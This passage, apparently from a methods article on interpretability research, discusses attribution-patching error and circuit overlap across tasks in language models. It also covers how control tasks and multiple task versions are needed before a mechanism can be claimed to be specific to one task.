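| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 20% | 20% |

If attribution patching found a site on one of these tasks but not another, the difference could easily come from the estimates. The kind of corruption may also have contributed to the variation, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the sentences about John and Mary but inserted a random token on the other two tasks. A researcher who used different kinds of corruption for a target and a control task would face the same problem.

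Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher selects. On the sentences about John and Mary, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang correct for curvature with extra backward passes, which reduced the error on these sentences from 18% to 3% in five steps. For facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error only from 53% to 49%, so corrected estimates can still be poor evidence of a difference between tasks.

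Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily reduce the error in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because errors recur, a larger dataset can make a false difference between tasks look more certain.

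On a single prompt, the errors of many components also have the same sign. The specificity contrast would remove an error common to all sites, but not one confined to the selected site. Zhang and colleagues used measured effects from a few prompts to learn each component's typical error. Correcting for it reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. These errors depend on the task, so a researcher would need to learn separate corrections for the target and the control.

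Researchers usually check attribution patching by running real patches on the sites with the largest estimates. This removes false positives but not false negatives, and selecting sites separately for each task can miss evidence that a site also affects the control. For example, attribution patching might correctly select a head on the target task but underestimate its effect on the control. The researcher would then confirm the head's effect on the target and never measure its effect on the control. A claim of specificity therefore requires real patches on both tasks for every site selected on either, and for the comparison sites.

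## Comparing many tasks at once

A single control task doesn't show how much the model's mechanisms for two tasks usually overlap. If a site matters for both rhymes and opposites, the two tasks may share a mechanism, or the site may matter for nearly everything the model does. If the site matters only for rhymes, the same difference might appear between almost any two sets of prompts. Interpreting either result requires knowing the usual overlap, which several studies have measured by finding circuits for many tasks and comparing every pair.

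### Overlap and cross-task performance

Suppose the circuits for two tasks each contain ten attention heads and share six of them. The usual measure of overlap is the *Jaccard index*, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 6/14, or about 0.43. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits.

Some overlap arises by chance, and the amount depends on the size of the circuits. Two random circuits that each contain 10% of a model's units would have an index of about 0.05. If each contained 0.1%, the index would be about 0.0005.

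Another way to compare circuits is to test how well the circuit for task A performs task B. The researcher runs the model on task B, keeps A's circuit intact and replaces everything else with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. The score, called *faithfulness*, has the same form as the patching effect:

faithfulness = (circuit only − nothing intact) / (full model − nothing intact)

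Suppose the logit difference on task B is 4 in the full model and −2 when every component is ablated. With only B's own circuit intact it is 3, so that circuit's faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83. With only A's circuit intact it is −1, so the faithfulness of A's circuit on task B is 1/6, or 0.17. Some studies reverse the test by ablating A's circuit and measuring how much performance on task B drops.

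Overlap does not always predict cross-task performance. If the six shared heads only process the prompt and the four others in each circuit determine the answer, the circuits would overlap heavily, but neither could do the other's task. If a model has redundant heads, two circuits with few heads in common might each perform both tasks.

### Why the size of the unit changes the answer

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the sentences about John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. They used 1,000 examples per task and, for each example, selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

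They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. They also used EAP-IG and RelP, two refinements of attribution patching. To measure specificity, they ablated each circuit by setting it to zero. For each task, they took the damage from ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

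| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Part of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (EAP-IG, RelP) | 89%, 78% | 4%, 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit (EAP-IG, RelP) | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of heads and blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but the neurons used varied so much between examples that a task's circuit included only a small part of those used in any one example. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

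The size of the unit matters because a large unit can contain separate mechanisms. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If addition depended on 50 of them and science questions on a different 50, both circuits would include the block and ablating it would damage both tasks, even though the circuits shared no neurons.

Some shared components seem to have general roles. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six circuits, 14 of them MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to a marker at the start of the text, and another to the words that mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in the sentences about John and Mary.

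However, a floor effect makes the 0.7-point gap weak evidence that the tasks use the same computations. The EAP-IG circuits for single examples in Gemma 2 2B contained, on average, 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at everything, so ablating any task's circuit would do similar damage even if the tasks used different neurons in each block. Ablating the RelP circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating matched random sets did, but only by about 11% of baseline accuracy, which leaves little task-related damage to compare.

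Li and Subramani also separated the components that two circuits shared from those that only one contained. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks, so heads and blocks can be fairly specific. For the other five tasks, however, ablating the unshared components harmed unrelated tasks at least about as much as the task the circuit was found for.

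A neuron circuit may also seem specific to a task only because its neurons respond to the wording of the prompts. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. For the sentences about John and Mary, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

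None of the other five tasks is a matched control for addition. A neuron that responds to digits could appear only in the addition circuit even if it does no adding. Choosing the larger of two numbers would be a better control task.

Changing the method also altered the circuits more than changing the task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher should therefore use the same method on the target and control tasks, and should not take a background rate from a study that used another method.

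### Ten tasks in five models

Neuroscientists have found regions of the human brain that respond to language but not to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five language models. Five of their ten tasks tested *formal* ability, or getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five tested *functional* ability, such as reasoning and recalling facts.

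If the models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for formal tasks should overlap a lot with one another and little with circuits for functional tasks. Formal circuits did overlap little with functional ones, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the small overlap between the groups is not evidence of a boundary between them. A researcher who had compared only one grammar task with one reasoning task would have seen just the first result and might have concluded that the model keeps grammar separate from reasoning.

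Although the circuits share few connections, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, and functional circuits likewise did better on functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues take this as a sign that formal tasks may share mechanisms after all. The shared connections may be especially important, or different connections may do equivalent work.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

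Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks, of which 8 covered language, 20 formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 physical reasoning and 9 social reasoning. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects on the answer, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had selected units by their activity.

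The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks automatically by overlap also produced groups close to the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Han and colleagues then tested the selected neurons with disrupting patches. While the model ran on one task, they replaced the activations of neurons selected for another task with those from a version of the same problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not. The difference was largest for formal reasoning (32.0% against 3.0%), but the language neurons were the most selective. Patching them lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks from other domains. The difference for social reasoning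 was much smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

The contrast depends on how many neurons one counts. The last column below shows the overlap expected if each task's neurons were drawn at random from the whole model.

| Neurons counted | Same domain | Different domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
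| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Overlap within a domain is 5.4 times the overlap between domains in the first row but only 1.4 times in the last. The most important neurons are therefore the most specialised, and the larger sets include many that serve several domains. Even in the second row, tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as random sets would. That random baseline is somewhat too low, because important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. Still, a few neurons evidently matter for very different tasks, so it is normal for a target and an unrelated control to share a handful of neurons.

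Overlap between tasks in the same domain could reflect similar prompts rather than shared reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and three of the social tasks used a similar one. The tasks in a domain also resemble each other in meaning. After Han and colleagues accounted for similarity between the prompts, belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap, but the size of the effect depended on how they measured similarity. Being in the same domain raised overlap by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three simpler measures, but by only 0.14 with a measure that compares the meaning of whole sentences. Much of the apparent effect of domain may therefore come from what the prompts are about.

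Han and colleagues also argue against this explanation by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. They found a separation between language and reasoning but little among the three kinds of reasoning. If the prompts alone produced the pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too. This is good evidence that the pattern depends on the ability to do the tasks. But GPT-2 failed mainly because it gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, so it may not have used the templates in the way a capable model does. The large models could still have neurons for answering questions in a particular format. A direct test would compare the overlap between physical and social tasks that share a template with the overlap between two physical tasks that use different templates.

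### How far the findings disagree

The claim that circuits are not specific and the claim that models are modular come from studying units of different sizes. When Li and Subramani used neurons, they too found specific circuits, which had almost no overlap except those for the easy and hard science questions. Their models were also much smaller than the ones Han and colleagues studied, and nobody has tested heads and blocks in the same way on the larger models.

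The results on language tasks are easier to reconcile than they look. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap among these tasks, while Han and colleagues found a shared set of neurons, but the overlap among the eight language tasks in the latter study was only 9.9%. That is ten times their overlap with other tasks (1.0%), yet for two language tasks, over 80% of the neurons selected for each would still not be selected for the other. One could therefore use the 9.9% figure to argue that the tasks share a mechanism, by comparing it with the background rate, or that they mostly do not, by comparing it with complete overlap. The studies also compared different units, since Han and colleagues compared neurons and Hanna and colleagues compared circuits made of components and the connections between them.

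### Versions of one task

These comparisons treat each task as having a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested that assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They began by mixing equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and finding one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were addition and *entity binding*, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them.

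| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks well, although the circuit for each task fails at the other. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit. High performance on two tasks therefore does not show that the tasks share a mechanism, because the circuit may contain a separate one for each.

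Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the complexity, the grammar or the subject matter but not what the model had to do. For example, a sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use the passive voice. They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 prompts from another version. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than the variation they estimated from resampling the test prompts. They compared 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

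| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, including all the repeated-sequence pairs.

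Some failures to transfer were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits also overlapped less when the positions were further apart, with an overlap of 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Across all 136 pairs, though, overlap did not predict transfer well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

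A failure to transfer does not always mean a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues point out that when transfer works in only one direction, one version may need everything the other needs plus something more. Their test also counts a small shortfall as a failure if it exceeds the noise. Resampling the test prompts does not show how much a circuit would change if they found it again from 600 new prompts of the same version, and some of the 86 one-way results could reflect that instability. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

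Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the examples by how strongly each connection affects each example before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which further tests must confirm. A researcher could use the same method to check whether the prompts for a control task are as uniform as they look.

The background rate also has to come from the same model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated several types of attention head in three models with about a billion active parameters, again using sentences like those about John and Mary. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell most, by 82 percentage points, when the heads that attend to the previous word were ablated. Ablating heads of this type in OLMo 1B raised accuracy by 6 points. The largest drop in that model, 32 points, came from ablating the heads that attend to the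 repeated name. In OLMoE 1B-7B, the largest drop came from ablating the heads that attend to the right answer. A type of head that is necessary for a task in one model may therefore be irrelevant to it in another.

### The difference that a control has to exceed

If two versions of the same task can have different circuits, a difference between a target and a control is evidence of different functions only when it is larger than the difference between versions of the same task. To compare rhymes with opposites, a researcher would therefore write several versions of each task and measure transfer between all of them. The figures below are made up.

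| Circuits found on one version and tested on | Average faithfulness, case 1 | Average faithfulness, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the same task | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A version of the other task | 0.55 | 0.15 |

In the first case, switching from rhymes to opposites has barely more effect than rewording the prompt, so the result gives no reason to think the model treats the tasks differently. In the second, switching tasks has an effect that rewording does not explain.

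The same reasoning applies to patching a single site. In the rhyme experiment on Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline succeeded in 63% of samples on average, but the rate for individual word pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. If one set of opposites gave a rate of 45%, it would be 18 points below the rhyme average but still within the range for individual rhyme pairs. Part of that range is sampling error, because each pair had only 20 samples. The researcher would therefore need more samples as well as more pairs.

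Adding prompts to one version of each task makes the measured difference between those two versions more precise but provides no information about other versions. Generalizing to other versions requires testing more of them. Suppose the researcher tests the result by regrouping the versions into two sets at random, as Han and colleagues did with tasks and domains. With three versions of each task, there are only ten possible groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four of each, there are 35, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03.

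The versions should also vary in the ways that the target and control differ by accident, such as prompt length, template and subject. If all the rhyme prompts share one template and all the opposites prompts share another, even a large difference between the tasks could come from the templates. If the versions of the target do not transfer to each other, the claim of localisation should be limited to the versions that do. Based on the evidence from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "retrieves the first item in a list" may describe a circuit better than "binds entities".
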